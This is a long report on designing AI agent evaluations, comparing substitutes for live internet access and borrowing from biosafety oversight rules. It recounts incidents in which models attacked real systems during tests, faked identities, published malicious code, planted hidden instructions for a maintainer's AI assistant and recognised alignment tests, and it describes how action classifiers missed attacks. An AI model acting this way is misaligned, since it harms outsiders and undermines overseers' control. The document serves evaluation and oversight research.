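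To keep exploration apart from confirmation, the network suggests dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five tasks, use 70–80% to refine the set-up, and save the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 40 tasks, they might use three for exploration, 28 for refinement and nine for the final test. They shouldn't look at those nine until they have stopped making changes. The network says that failing to keep these sets apart is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

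The evaluator in the opening scene has only one server, so there is nothing to divide. New attempts on the same server could confirm that the agent can break into it with the page available. The evaluator would need more servers with different flaws to learn whether documentation helps the agent with hacking in general.

AISI's structured protocol for elicitation experiments turns similar advice into a checklist. Researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, in which information from the final test gets into the earlier work. Afterwards they report both negative and positive results in a shared format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, so badly run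 experiments could miss large improvements. The protocol is meant to make experiments reproducible and comparable, not to determine whether they are safe to run.

Preregistration goes further by fixing the plan before any data come in. In the International Network's version, evaluators document, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model. Drafting the report early forces them to decide what a failure would mean before they have one to explain away. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations.

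The main difficulty is that evaluators of a new model don't know what it will do. *Promises and Pitfalls of Piloting*, a preprint about pilot studies, makes the general point that researchers often have to justify design decisions before they can know the consequences. A plan that tried to foresee every surprise would be very long and still miss some. Preregistration still allows unplanned work, and it lets readers see which parts were unplanned. For example, because Starace had preregistered the comparison of scaffolds, readers could see where the tools differed from the plan and allow for it.

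Clinical researchers also plan for surprises by running adaptive trials, in which they may drop a dose, recruit more patients or stop early because of the results so far, provided that they wrote the rules beforehand. The rules have to account for how many times they look at the data. If researchers test a useless drug at the usual 5% significance level at five evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as one result is significant, they have about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. Using a stricter level of about 1.6% at each point lowers that chance to 5%.

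An evaluator could plan the hacking test in the same way, perhaps starting with ten offline attempts. If all ten fail and at least three stall while looking for documentation, the agent gets a copy of the manufacturer's page for ten more. If any of those succeed, the evaluator runs 50 new attempts, half with the page and half without. The page would then be a planned condition instead of a mid-study change, and the comparison would be fair.

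A statistically sound plan can still be unsafe, however. A rule that connected the agent to the open internet after ten failures could be just as rigorous, but it would give the agent that access when it was stuck. Adaptive trials also have rules for stopping when patients come to harm. The equivalent here would be halting the study at the first unsanctioned action. An agent that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 did would trigger that rule after about five runs on average, provided that monitoring caught the misbehavior.

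Whatever the plan, the final report should list every set-up the evaluators tried and the number of attempts for each. In the example with five equally good set-ups, readers who saw only the best result, four successes in ten, could mistake it for a finding. If the report shows that the five scored two, one, four, two and one, readers can add them up to ten successes in 50 and see that the best one was probably lucky. Safety results need the same detail, because readers can't work out a bound on the risk from "no concerning behaviour" unless they know whether it describes three runs or three thousand, and whether the model had a network connection.

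## Can evaluators learn the same thing without granting real access?

An evaluator can sometimes learn what a stuck agent would do with a browser without connecting the agent to the internet, for example by asking it or by having a person fetch pages for it. How well these alternatives work depends largely on whether the evaluator wants to know what the agent can do or what it would choose to do. AISI makes this distinction in *Investigating models for misalignment*, contrasting capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether a model will actually misbehave.

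Evaluators need accurate information and working software to test what an agent can do. Testing what it would choose to do requires the agent to treat the situation as real. Most substitutes for real access meet one of these needs better than the other.

### Asking the model

The easiest substitute is to pause the agent and ask what it would do with internet access. Anthropic did something similar when investigating its incidents. Researchers cut off a saved transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human as if someone had interrupted the run, and recorded the model's answer.

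Asking a model what it would do can show whether it knows a rule, but is a poor guide to whether it will follow it. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans.

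The wording of the question also affects the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to access the company it was attacking. When the researchers then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it had no permission. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note.

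The evaluator in the opening scene could still ask the agent what it hoped to find on the manufacturer's page. If the answer was specific, the evaluator would at least know what to look for in the manual.

### Tools whose results another model invents

Evaluators can also give the agent a browser that isn't connected to any network. When the agent requests a page, a second model writes plausible content for it. The agent can "send" emails or "publish" software this way too, and it gets back only text.

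In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic has released publicly, an auditor model follows a description of a scenario, playing the user and simulating the tools' responses. The auditor can invent a new tool in the middle of a conversation, so it can simulate the decision that the evaluator in the opening scene is considering. It might let the agent fail offline three times and then offer it a browser. If the agent only reads documentation, the auditor could add an email account, then a payment card, to test what the agent does with each. Evaluators can repeat this hundreds of times without affecting anyone outside the test.

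Simulated access works well for finding out what an agent is inclined to do with more access, but poorly for finding out whether the access would help it. The auditor doesn't know what the manufacturer's page contains. If it invents a weakness in the program, the agent may appear to break in through a flaw that doesn't exist.

The auditor can also affect how often the agent misbehaves. Anthropic's auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects to see higher rates of it than in a fixed environment.

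### Copies and recordings

A copy runs real software on isolated machines. The cyber ranges that AISI uses are copies, and evaluators could add a private package registry or a mail server to one. An attack on a copied server either works or doesn't, so copies measure skill much better than invented tools do. But copies take more work to build and contain only what their designers thought to include. A copied code-hosting site also has no maintainers for the agent to deceive unless somebody plays them.

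Recorded web content is cheaper. Evaluators save real pages before the test, and a local server returns them when the agent requests them. For the agent in the opening scene, they might save the manufacturer's documentation and some public articles about the program, but leave out any walkthrough of the exercise. The agent then gets accurate information but can't look up the answer.

An agent working from a recording of web pages can't log in, post anything or submit a form, and it gets an error if it requests a page that nobody saved. Evaluators can review these failed requests and decide which pages to add for the next set of runs. A recording can show whether reading the pages would have helped the agent, but not what the agent would do on a site that responds to it.

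### A person between the agent and the internet

Evaluators can instead have a person read every action the agent requests and either carry it out or refuse, as ARC Evals did in some of its 2023 tests. If the agent asks for the manufacturer's page, the person can paste in its text. If it asks to publish a malicious package, the person can refuse, and the evaluators still learn that it tried. The person could also return an invented result and let the agent continue in simulation.

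Having a person carry out each approved action is the closest of these substitutes to real access, because the actions really happen. It also carries some of the same risks. Even a request to read a web page can send information out, because the agent can put text in the address. It is safer for the person to search for the page than to paste in the agent's link.

The main difficulty is that human review is slow. The Mythos 5 run in which the model published a malicious package contained about 1,880 actions. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 31 hours to review them all. Many would also look harmless on their own, such as registering an email account, which was one of the steps towards publishing the package.

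Software can screen the actions first. In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a classifier checks proposed actions, and the user decides what to do after three denials in a row. Anthropic tested the classifier on its incident transcripts and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like an ordinary hacking exercise. A person who saw only the denied actions would have missed most of that attack.

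### Replaying the summer's incidents

When AISI first reported its incident, it did not yet know at what point the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both investigated by replaying parts of their runs from a saved point. They changed something the model had seen and let it continue, while a second model made up the tool results.

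These replays change the context in a controlled way, after the fact and without a live target. Everything before the edit stays the same, and researchers can replay the unedited version repeatedly for comparison. Isolating the effect of one change is much harder in a live study.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes replays from two points in the Mythos 5 run, one before the model had done anything harmful and one as it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as certificate details, or signs that it was fake. At the later point, signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with either kind of sign.

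The researchers then told the model, in a line added to a tool's output, that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A reminder of the task's scope also worked, but its effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, and in 40% when three turns of its own work followed. If an evaluator grants access with a warning at the start of a ten-hour run, the warning will probably have little effect by the end.

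Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed this rate (67%). A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut it to 23%, and almost all of the remaining actions only involved reading. A firmer note from the operator stopped the actions completely.

The most useful result for an evaluator with a stuck agent came from the research model, which had lost contact with its target. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model discovered the loss, it always gave up within four turns, but in replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. Evaluators can add this option to any test without giving the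 agent new access.

AISI's replays began later in an attack. When a long run fills a model's memory, the model writes a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software maintainer, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, with a limit of 50 turns.

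When asked separately, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope once it had about four clarifications. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays even with all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25 replays. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

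Mythos 5 stopped after one blunt sentence in Anthropic's replays but ignored 16 clarifications in AISI's. Timing may explain part of this, since AISI's replays began after the agent had created a fake account and posted hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) similarly summarises the October findings: recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The position of the information may also matter, since Anthropic put its sentence in the latest tool output, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary.

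Researchers can't use replays to measure how often a fresh agent would start an attack, because the model begins with a record of its own bad behaviour and may continue it. They have to run the task from the beginning instead.

### Replica tasks

Both organisations also built simulated hacking exercises that resembled the incidents. Anthropic's exercise had no solution within the stated scope, and Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios in its own version of Petri, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. It counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

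| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in both Anthropic's exercise and AISI's, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. Opus 5 looks fairly dangerous in Anthropic's exercise and almost harmless in AISI's. Some of that difference comes from what was counted, since AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack and Anthropic's includes earlier steps such as faking an identity. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Opus 5 would attack someone during an ordinary evaluation.

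Low scores can also have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't complete an attack, the explanation they wrote most often in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a model that stops at an obstacle may go further when there isn't one. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because the model ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

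When no model misbehaves in a simulation, adding a control can make that result more informative. None of the released Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked a simulated Hugging Face in a simplified version of OpenAI's July incident. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the released models' results weren't simply due to a simulation that couldn't produce the attack.

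### When the model recognises the simulation

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that a model may detect that it is in a simulation. If it behaves differently when nothing is at stake, evaluators may learn little about what it would do with a real connection.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two forms of this problem. If a model thinks its surroundings are fake, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and so look more dangerous than it is. If it thinks someone is testing its behaviour, it may instead behave better than usual and look safer than it is.

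Both forms were common. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident replays. GPT-5.6 Sol said the same in 24% of its runs, and the other models did in fewer than 10%. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of its answers. A model's written reasoning can therefore greatly understate its ability to recognise a test.

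These simulations are hard to make convincing. Opus 5 considered verifying a site's security certificate cryptographically, a check that a model can't pass if it only writes plausible text. Anthropic noted that messages from simulated humans in its simulations may read as if a language model wrote them. A copy that runs real software would pass the certificate check more easily, but an agent might still wonder why so many of the sites it needs are on one network.

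In every run of Anthropic's replica where a model did severe harm, the model believed that something about the situation was fake. In its harmful runs, Mythos 5 usually believed that the whole environment was fake, but in 24% of them it accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people were bots or actors. One could conclude that the replica shows only how models behave towards fake targets.

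I think bad behaviour in a simulation still matters. Mythos 5 also attacked real targets while calling them simulated, so a model that behaves well only when it believes its target is real gives outsiders little protection. Models sometimes suspect a simulation in ordinary work too: OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated.

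Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays, but AISI thinks this may be partly because the model more often suspected it was in an alignment test. Evaluators therefore shouldn't give a model more access just because it behaved well in a simulation.

### Why did newer models do better?

Anthropic and AISI agree that Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved better in these experiments. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that these later models also began the attack from AISI's incident far less often in Anthropic's replays. The two organisations disagree about how much of the improvement is due to training.

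Anthropic thinks better training probably helped. It had prepared some impossible training tasks for Mythos 5 that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It later gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more alignment training of this kind, and the copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

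AISI can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test. Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully resolve this uncertainty, since it measured biased reasoning in simulations too. Training on impossible tasks could teach a model to stop at a real boundary, to notice when a task looks like one of those tests, or both.

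Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 concluded more often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 that its surroundings were simulated, and that the two newer models took fewer severe actions even when they reached the same conclusion. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model might be slower to decide that a software maintainer is fake but quicker to suspect that someone is watching how it treats the maintainer. An evaluator deciding whether to connect one of the newer models has good evidence that it is less reckless in simulations than Mythos 5, but much weaker evidence about what it would do on the internet when it didn't suspect a test.

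### What still needs a real connection

A substitute can settle most questions about missing information. If the evaluator in the opening scene gives the agent a saved copy of the manufacturer's page, and the agent repeatedly breaks in with it but not without it, the agent succeeded because of the page. A copied server can show whether the agent's attack code works. A replay can show how an agent responds to a warning or a change in its instructions better than a live run can, because researchers can repeat the same moment with and without the change. A simulation can show that a model is willing to attack outsiders, but not that it is unwilling.

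Without connecting the model, evaluators can test their network restrictions by running an ordinary program that tries to reach forbidden addresses.

Evaluators need the live internet, rather than a recording, to test whether an agent could keep up with sites that change during a run, get past a company's current defences or persuade a stranger to help. Even then, they can often limit the agent to people who have agreed to take part and systems whose owners have given permission. They would learn less about how unsuspecting strangers would react, but that is a reasonable trade-off to avoid experimenting on them.

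Real access may not show how a model behaves when it knows that its actions are real, although this is the question that seems to need real access most. Mythos 5 was on the real internet for hours and kept writing that it was in a simulation. An evaluator who had connected it to keep it from believing this would still have had the same problem, and would also have had to deal with a live attack.

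AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that since its July incident the institute has tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It says the institute could then resume most of its evaluation work. Much of that work evidently didn't need the open access it had before.

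## How does biosafety govern changes to an approved experiment?

If no substitute will answer the question and the evaluator still wants to connect the agent, someone has to decide whether to allow it. Biologists who work with engineered microbes face similar decisions when an experiment gives a puzzling result and the obvious next step has not been approved and might make the microbe more dangerous. In the United States, they have had written rules for this kind of work for nearly 50 years.

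### From risk assessment to approval

The current rules are the US National Institutes of Health guidelines (NIH, 2024) on research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that researchers have joined together or made artificially). They cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money for it, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding.

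The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, makes the first risk assessment, starting from the biological agent's risk group. The groups range from 1, for agents not associated with disease in healthy adults, to 4, for agents likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. The investigator then considers what the experiment will do with the agent, because this can change the precautions needed. These precautions are grouped into four biosafety levels, each combining working practices, equipment and building design. Researchers may grow dengue virus at the second level, for example, but NIH recommends stricter containment if they give it to animals or study how it spreads.

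The investigator's assessment goes to the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews and approves work with engineered biological material. The committee has at least five members, and at least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. It independently assesses the containment needed and examines the facilities and staff training. Members can't review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

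NIH requires more approval for some kinds of work than for others:

| Work | Who must agree before it starts |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | NIH's director and the committee, after at least 15 days of public comment |
| Cloning genes for the most potent toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee |
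| Most work that modifies disease-causing agents | The committee |
| Certain lower-risk work | Nobody, but the investigator notifies the committee on starting |
| Exempt work | Nobody |

Approval covers only the experiment described in the application. Investigators may not start or modify research that needs the biosafety committee's approval until they have it, and they must submit later changes to the protocol, such as a new source of DNA. Lowering the level of containment usually requires NIH's approval as well.

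In the opening scene, the agent is contained in a practice network with no outside connection. Giving it a browser would both change what it can do and weaken its containment. A biologist making a comparable change would have to stop and ask the biosafety committee, and probably NIH too.

Full committee review is slow for small changes, and NIH wants to relax it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy to replace the guidelines. Under the draft, investigators would need approval only for changes that could affect the original safety assessment. A single committee member or a small group could approve minor amendments, but would have to tell the full committee and could refer difficult cases to it. The current rules don't permit such delegation, according to a comparison NIH (2026) published with the draft. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the existing guidelines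 stay in force until six months after NIH publishes a final version.

The draft would save committees a lot of work, but it relies more on the investigator's judgment. The investigator, who wants to make the change, will normally be the one who has to notice that it could affect the safety assessment before anyone can review it. An evaluator who thinks of a browser as a minor convenience would likewise fail to notice that giving the model one could affect safety.

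### When nobody knows how dangerous the agent is

Risk groups work well for agents that doctors have studied for years. For an organism built from several sources, NIH tells investigators to consider the highest risk group among those sources and to assume at first that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. They must also consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts. If it could, they may need stricter containment, at least until they know more.

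If the guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, a committee can't authorise it until NIH has set the containment for it. The draft policy would extend this to novel agents. If the standard biosafety handbook doesn't recommend a containment level for one, NIH would set the minimum, and the committee could add precautions but not remove them. The draft's examples of novel agents include organisms designed with the help of AI. NIH also warns that an agent isn't necessarily harmless just because it isn't on the lists of dangerous ones.

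Under the biosafety approach, evaluators would start a new model with the restrictions suited to the most dangerous model it might plausibly resemble, then loosen them as evidence came in. AISI did the opposite when it gave each new model the same internet access as its predecessors.

Evidence gathered under strict containment may not justify loosening it. Biologists can often show in the laboratory that a weakened virus has lost the ability to cause disease, and NIH accepts such data when it decides whether to lower containment. Evaluators have no equivalent test for a model, because offline runs without problems are weak evidence of what it would do online.

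### The European and British rules

European law on engineered microbes requires review in a broader range of circumstances. Under Directive 2009/41/EC, anyone who uses genetically modified microorganisms in containment must assess the risk and assign the work to one of four classes, from negligible to high risk. If the class is in doubt, they must use the stricter protections unless they have enough evidence to justify weaker ones and the national authority agrees. Work in the two highest classes needs the authority's consent before it begins.

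Users must inform the authority as soon as possible if they change the work, or learn something new, in a way that could have significant consequences for its risks. They must also review the risk assessment immediately if they suspect that it is out of date or that the containment is no longer adequate.

Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 use the same four classes and a similar test of significance. Users notify the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and take advice on the risk assessment from a genetic modification safety committee.

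The provision on new information would be especially useful in AI testing. A rule limited to deliberate changes would not have covered AISI's problem, because the models changed while their access stayed the same. Under a European-style rule, the arrival of a much more capable model would itself have been a reason to reassess.

However, "significant" is vague, and the user is the first to judge whether a change meets that standard. The American rule is easier to follow because investigators don't have to judge how much a change matters before they submit it. NIH's draft would bring the two systems closer together, with the same gain in speed and the same reliance on the researcher's judgment.

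### Changes that can't wait

Biosafety committees and AI evaluators could both use an exception found in the American rules on research with human subjects. Under 45 CFR 46.108, institutions must have procedures to ensure that investigators follow the approved plan until an ethics board approves a change. Investigators may depart from the plan without approval only when this is necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. For example, a doctor running a drug trial can stop giving a patient a drug that seems to be harming them and tell the board afterwards, but needs approval before doubling the dose.

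The two changes are treated differently because a doctor who stops the drug unnecessarily loses some of the trial's data, while one who doubles the dose unnecessarily may hurt a patient. Review is worth the delay before doubling the dose, but not before stopping the drug.

An evaluator who sees an agent behaving strangely online should likewise be able to disconnect it at once without asking anyone, but should need approval to connect it. The exception would need different wording for AI tests because it protects research subjects, while the people most at risk from an agent are outsiders. It also wouldn't cover an evaluator who gave a stuck agent internet access to save a failing study, because a failing study isn't a hazard to anyone.

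Some changes can remove one hazard and add another. Suppose an agent has left malicious code on a public site, and the quickest way to remove it is to give the agent back its credentials and tell it to clean up. That might eliminate the hazard, but it also restores the access the agent has just misused. A member of staff could remove the code instead, so the exception shouldn't apply.

### Bird flu and the second method

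One of the best-known disputes in biosafety involved researchers who changed their approach after a negative result. In 2012, Herfst, Fouchier and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam reported in *Science* that they had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. To test whether the virus could acquire this ability, they first made targeted mutations. When the mutated virus didn't spread through the air, they turned to repeated passage, transferring the virus from one animal to the next, and it became transmissible.

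The negative result left the researchers in much the same position as the evaluator with the stuck agent. They couldn't tell whether the virus was unable to spread this way or the first method wasn't enough to show that it could. The second method also gave them less control. Researchers choose targeted mutations themselves, but during passage the virus changes on its own, so they know less beforehand about what they will end up with. An evaluator gives up control in a similar way by giving an agent access to the internet instead of a particular page.

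The *Science* paper shows which of the two steps came first, but not that the researchers improvised the second or took it without permission. The case is therefore better evidence of how a null result can lead to a riskier method than of anyone breaking a rule.

Most of the public argument came after the work was finished. In December 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended removing important details from the paper submitted to *Science* and from a related paper submitted to *Nature* by a team led by Kawaoka. In March 2012, it supported publishing revised versions. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year. Because the virus already existed, the board could advise on who should learn how the researchers had made it, but not on whether they should take the second step.

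The case also shows why a rule's definition of a change matters. NIH's current guidelines are based on technique and cover viruses that researchers have altered with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. The Rotterdam virus already had engineered mutations, so this kind of definition would still have covered it during passage. But a laboratory that used only passage on an unmodified virus could have sought the same result outside the guidelines. NIH's draft closes this gap by counting stable genetic changes from passage as genetic modification.

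AI evaluators could make the same mistake if they wrote rules about particular tools. A rule that required approval for a browser wouldn't cover a package installer, though an agent might be able to reach much of the internet with either. A safer rule would require approval for anything that lets the agent reach a system outside the sandbox.

### EcoHealth and the tenfold limit

In the second case, the funder and the researchers agreed beforehand on a result that would stop the work. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses, and some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, NIH staff asked whether the experiments fell under a federal pause on funding some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced abilities. They decided the experiments did not, but added a condition similar to one EcoHealth had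 offered. If an engineered virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, the researchers had to stop all experiments with it and report to NIH.

In October 2021, Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress that mice infected with one engineered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. He called the result unexpected, but wrote that EcoHealth had failed to report it right away, as its grant required. NIH also said that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.

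EcoHealth disputed this, saying that it had reported the data in its April 2018 annual progress report and that NIH had raised no concerns at the time. It also argued that the result hadn't crossed the limit, because the researchers had measured the virus's genetic material instead of live virus, and the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

The inspector general of the US health department criticised both NIH and EcoHealth in January 2023. NIH had identified risks in the research but hadn't monitored it effectively, and it hadn't followed up promptly on a later progress report that was almost two years overdue. The department suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025.

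The two sides disagreed about whether the researchers had crossed the numerical limit, even though a number should have been easier to apply than a word like "significant". The condition limited growth but didn't specify how or when to measure it. An evaluator could leave the same kind of gap in a stopping rule, for example by promising to halt if the agent "attacks an outside system" without deciding whether a port scan counts.

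Even on EcoHealth's own account, the reporting didn't work. If the 2018 report included the result, NIH received it along with a year's other findings, and nobody there acted on it. If the researchers did cross the limit, the decision to stop was up to people who wanted the next result and worked in a laboratory that NIH didn't supervise directly. This problem seems to occur outside biology too. In June 2026, OpenAI staff received an alert from a cyber evaluation and let the run continue.

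### The current US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy within months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July 2026, replaces a 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens and on research that others could misuse.

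Under the new policy, research is dangerous gain-of-function work if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct agent. Federal agencies can't fund this research. They can fund work that only has the potential to produce such an outcome, but a new independent review body must first assess whether it falls under the ban.

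Investigators have to keep assessing their projects after they start. What they must do depends on what they find:

| What happens during the project | What the investigator must do |
|---|---|
| Work that the independent body hasn't reviewed turns out to have dangerous potential | Halt, analyse the risks and benefits with the institution's reviewers, and inform the funder |
| The risk rises in a project that the body has reviewed, because the research or its context has changed | Halt and notify the institution and the funder, who decide whether the safety plan needs changing or the project needs another review |
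| Any project may now meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research | Halt immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours |

These duties would have settled some of the questions in the EcoHealth case. An investigator would have had to report a surprising result without waiting for the annual report, even if nobody had sought it. Investigators who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Each year, the review body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that investigators declared to have no dangerous potential. These audits are useful because some investigators may prefer not to find any.

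The penalties could also discourage useful research if scientists can't tell what the rules cover. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, warning that the policy could be either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

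The system was still incomplete in the autumn of 2026. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page in early September, the projects NIH had paused would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements.

### How reliable are the committees?

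Biosafety committees have a mixed record. In 2004, the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, asked several hundred of them for their meeting minutes. Many didn't supply useful minutes, and some seemed to have hardly met. The group was campaigning against the expansion of biodefence research, so it had reason to look for failures, but a committee without minutes can't easily show that it reviewed anything.

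A biosafety committee can also properly approve an experiment that one of the research team's funders doesn't know about. In 2022, researchers at Boston University published a preprint about an engineered coronavirus that combined parts of two variants. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But an official at the NIH institute that had funded some of the team's research told the news site STAT that the team hadn't mentioned this experiment in its grant applications or made it clear in its progress reports. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to tell NIH. The two sides disagreed about which project the experiment belonged to, and therefore about whether that project had changed.

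Since June 2025, NIH has required biosafety committees to publish the minutes of all their meetings. The draft policy would make them use a standard template, which NIH says is meant to ensure consistency and quality. They would also have to publish incident reports, including reports of work that went ahead without approval. Institutions could report near misses confidentially to a new national centre, and NIH couldn't use those reports to punish them unless someone had been infected or something had escaped.

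Nobody seems to have measured how often biologists change an approved experiment without asking for approval. The known cases come from leaks, audits, accidents and published papers, so we can't tell from them whether most investigators follow the rule. AI evaluators who copied the committee system would therefore be adopting one with a long history but little evidence of how well it controls changes made partway through an experiment.

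### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Biologists have an agreed scale of containment, so an inspector can check that a laboratory has the airflow, equipment and procedures for its biosafety level. AI evaluators have no common scale for sandboxes, so two companies working on the same test may mean different things by "isolated", as Anthropic and Irregular discovered. In 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on biosafety levels, but they dealt mainly with how to secure and release a model, not with what it may reach during a test.

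Evaluators also have no equivalent of biosafety's lists of known agents. Dengue virus changes little from year to year, so a committee can rely on decades of experience with it, but every new AI model is a novel agent in NIH's sense. NIH's draft would require a central authority to set the containment for novel microbes. If evaluators followed the same rule, the authority would have to assess every model that anyone wanted to test. Evaluators would probably need to classify models by measured ability instead, and update the classes often.

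NIH's guidelines and the new gain-of-function policy are mainly conditions of federal funding. The government has acknowledged that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by privately funded laboratories. Large AI developers pay for their own tests, so rules attached to research grants would not cover most of them. The European rules apply to anyone who does the work, which makes them a better model for AI.

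Biosafety committees approve a protocol rather than each repetition of it, and one approval could likewise cover thousands of runs of an AI evaluation under the same conditions. The difference in speed is often the first objection to borrowing from biosafety, since no committee could review every run. But whether committees could keep up depends on how often evaluators want to change the approved conditions.

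Review can be too slow for changes made in the middle of an AI evaluation. The new US review body should finish within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. If METR's estimate of the growth in AI time horizons holds, the best models could handle tasks about three-quarters longer by the end of a 90-day review. Even a 30-day review would be too slow for an outside evaluator with a week of access. Delegated review, in which one committee member decides on a minor change, suits AI testing much better.

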